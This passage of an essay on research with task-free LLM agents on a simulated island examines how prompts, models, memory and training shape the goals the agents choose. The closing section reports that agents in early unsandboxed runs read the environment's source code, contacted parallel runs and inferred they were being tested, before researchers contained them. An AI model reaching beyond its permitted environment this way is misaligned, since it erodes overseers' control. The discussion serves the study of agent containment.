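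Removing nearly everything about Eko's character from the prompt changed Eko's goals little. This is the best evidence so far against the stronger reading of what Nachkov and colleagues claim. But the test is coarse. It compares which activities from a fixed list appear in the agents' notes, not how much time the agents spent on each or how long they kept going before they needed a reminder. With five runs, it could also miss a moderate difference.

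Much of the human guidance was still in place as well:

- The automatic message continued to tell the agents to keep doing whatever they wanted.
- The memory template asked them to label their notes as verified facts, mistakes or hypotheses, and to record what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. An agent that has to fill in such a file has a reason to run physics tests.
- The island's platforms had names like Peak, Summit, SteppingStone and TowerBase, which are close to being suggestions.
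- The coding assistant kept its own built-in instructions.

Names could matter more here than they did in the alchemy game, because anyone can guess what a summit is for. The researchers didn't run Eko on an island with invented names.

### Same file, different model

Changing the model had a much larger effect. Five agents ran on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, all with the full prompt and the same SOUL.md. Both groups took up a much narrower range of activities than the Claude agents. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, no Kimi agent reported drawing on the ground, and only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire.

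The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. One of them had placed four cubes as markers near the edges of the island. The hourly reset returned the cubes to the central pile, and for 29 sessions in a row the agent carried them back, walking about 400 metres each time. It then ran checks it had written to confirm that everything was in place. The system prompt told all the agents to keep their workspace "clean and well organized", and this one may have applied the instruction to the island too. The Kimi agents were more adventurous. One built a tower of eleven cubes, which collapsed when the agent added the twelfth and last. It rebuilt the tower and added the twelfth cube again, with the same result.

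A model can behave like a caretaker even when it is given the description of a curious character, and another can behave like an explorer without that description. This suggests that training shapes the choice of goals more than the disposition file does. However, each model came with its own company's coding assistant, whose built-in prompt may also have affected the behavior. The comparison still fits Szeider's results, in which GPT-5 always found itself a project and Claude Opus never did.

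The setting also matters. *Read and Ignore* (2026) describes ten models left without a task among the files of public-service organisations. In the runs with an open-ended prompt, 97% of the agents read the records, but only 19% produced anything or chose a task, and 80% of the runs counted as idle. In about a third of the runs the agent said it needed an instruction, compared with 1% in an empty sandbox. Agents evidently treat official records as somebody else's work, whereas they treat an island full of loose cubes as something to play with. They don't seem to have held back because they had concluded that the files should be left alone, since they expressed that view in under 1% of the runs.

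### Identical starts, different lives

All 13 Claude agents started from the same files on the same island, but their histories were quite different. One became a climber, another a juggler and another an illustrator. In most runs of the alchemy game, by contrast, GPT-5 mostly made the same potion over and over.

Memory probably explains much of the difference. A model's answers contain some randomness, so one agent happens to try the rock in its third hour and another doesn't. The agent records whatever it finds in its notes, which influence every later session. Agent 12's mistake about jumping affected its later sessions in the same way. None of this came from a person, and it is the clearest case among these experiments of an agent's own experience determining which goals it pursues.

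The variety has limits, however. The agents differed mainly in how they divided their time among building, climbing, drawing, sports and experiments. Most of what they made is familiar, such as hearts, letters, a clock face, a butterfly, a Christmas tree and a "Cathedral". Nothing on the island could have given them the idea of Orion or basketball. Those ideas came from human culture through the model's training text, and all thirteen agents used the same model, so they drew on the same ideas.

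### Is it only replay?

*Is this machine playing?* argues that replaying examples memorised in training can't be the whole explanation. The agents were in a world that didn't exist when Claude was trained, and they learned things there that helped them with later tasks.

No document describes this island, so the agents couldn't rely on guides that players had written, as Voyager could in Minecraft. The edits to agent 2's memory show that it knew how to make cubes from its notes and wasn't reciting something from its training.

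It is harder to tell where the agents got their goals than what they knew. An agent can discover how to make extra cubes while on the island, yet get the idea of spelling its name with them from its training. Claude's training text includes many castaways, children with building blocks, and players who build monuments in sandbox games. A model that reads "You are a being living in your world" could draw on these even if it had never seen this world before. The memory edits are not evidence against this, because the researchers assigned the goals in those tests.

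Goals that would make no sense anywhere else are the better evidence against replay. Agent 1 tried to find out why its cube had gone six units too high, a goal it could only have set after measuring the height. Agent 9 worked out how to "wear" the ring. It couldn't place the ring around itself, because the "place" command fails if Eko's own body is in the way. So it put the ring on the spot where Eko reappears after falling off the island, and then walked off the edge. Each particular goal came from the agent's situation on the island, although the general idea is still borrowed, since people have investigated odd measurements and dressed up before.

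To find out how common such goals are, one could check whether a reader who had never heard of the island could have predicted each goal in the transcripts from the list of objects. The researchers could also put people on the island with the same six commands and no instructions. If people also built hearts and played basketball, we would learn little about machines in particular from the agents' choices.

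### A language model reads the transcripts

Thirteen 30-hour runs are too much for anyone to read closely, so the researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to describe what the agents, which were also Claude, had done. It divided each transcript into activities and also listed the activities in each agent's notes, both times using a fixed list of labels such as "tower", "mandala" and "bowling".

The researchers drew up the list after watching recordings, and they acknowledge that it limits how much variety they can measure. Anything not on the list is labeled "other", so an activity with no human name would be the easiest to overlook. The labels in the timelines also ignore anything shorter than five minutes, so they may leave out short games. The notes record what an agent believed it had done, and Agent 10's notes listed the false juggling record until the agent corrected them. The researchers did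 check some claims against the recordings, and the eight agents that reported climbing the Spire had done so.

Identifying play takes more judgement. A language model went through all 23 full-length runs with the complete prompt and reported 682 episodes, or about 38 per Claude agent, 22 per Kimi agent and 15 per GPT-5.5 agent. The instructions required an observable action for each episode and allowed the model to find none. But the model also read the agents' own commentary, and Claude's is lively, so part of the gap between the models could come from how they write. An agent that lays twelve cubes in a curve and writes about a memorial to its lost ring will seem more playful than one that does the same thing and logs the coordinates.

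Models can also disagree badly about such questions. Szeider had his six models rate how much conscious experience each of the 18 histories showed, on a scale from 1 to 10. The same history could get a 1 from one model and a 9 from another, and the average correlation between raters was only 0.23. Judging whether an agent stacked ten cubes is much easier, and judging whether it did so playfully falls somewhere in between. Human ratings for a sample of the hours would show how far to trust the models' ratings of the rest.

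### Keeping self-directed agents contained

The MIT researchers want to develop play further, as a stage of learning before an agent starts work. They also warn that an agent that sets its own goals may follow instructions less closely and become harder to oversee. They therefore recommend developing play alongside existing safety methods, with extra monitoring and only in suitable settings. They give a car on the road as an example of an unsuitable one.

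In the researchers' early runs, the agents had no sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer with no access to other files or the internet. Some agents read the source code of the island. Others found parallel runs of the experiment and began to interact with them. Some worked out from the names of the surrounding folders that they were the subjects of an experiment, and started writing notes about what it might be testing. Nobody had told them to do any of this, but it was reasonable behavior for agents instructed to be curious. The researchers then put every agent in a sandbox that could reach only the island.

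In Szeider's 18 runs, no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue past the end of its session. This is mildly reassuring, because the agents could have asked the operator. But they had no files to open and no other agents to find, so we can't tell from these runs what they would have done with the freedom the first Eko agents had.
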